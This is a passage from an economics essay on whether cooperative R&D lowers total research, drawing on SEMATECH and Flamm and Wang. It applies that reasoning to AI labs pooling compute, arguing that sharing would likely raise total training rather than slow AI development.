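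SEMATECH is the main evidence on the other side, since its members seem to have cut their research a little. But Flamm and Wang give two reasons why an industry's total research might not fall. Savings raise profits, which can attract new firms that do their own research. Sharing the early stages can also make later projects worthwhile. Suppose two labs each need $600 million of basic research and another $300 million of their own work to make a product that would earn $800 million. Alone, each would lose $100 million, so neither starts. If they split the basic research, each spends $600 million and makes $200 million in profit. Total research rises from nothing to $1.2 billion.

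*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do joint and separate research at the same time, and finds that the two reinforce each other. With two firms, joint work makes up between 20% and 80% of total research, and its share is higher when spillovers are large.

AI labs have had more uses for compute than chips to run them on, so a lab that avoided a training run by sharing would probably start another. It might use the chips to serve customers instead if further training no longer improved its models enough to pay for itself. Unless that happens, people who want sharing to slow AI down would also need the labs to accept a limit on research, because four equally sized labs that pooled their chips could train a model with four times the compute each has now.
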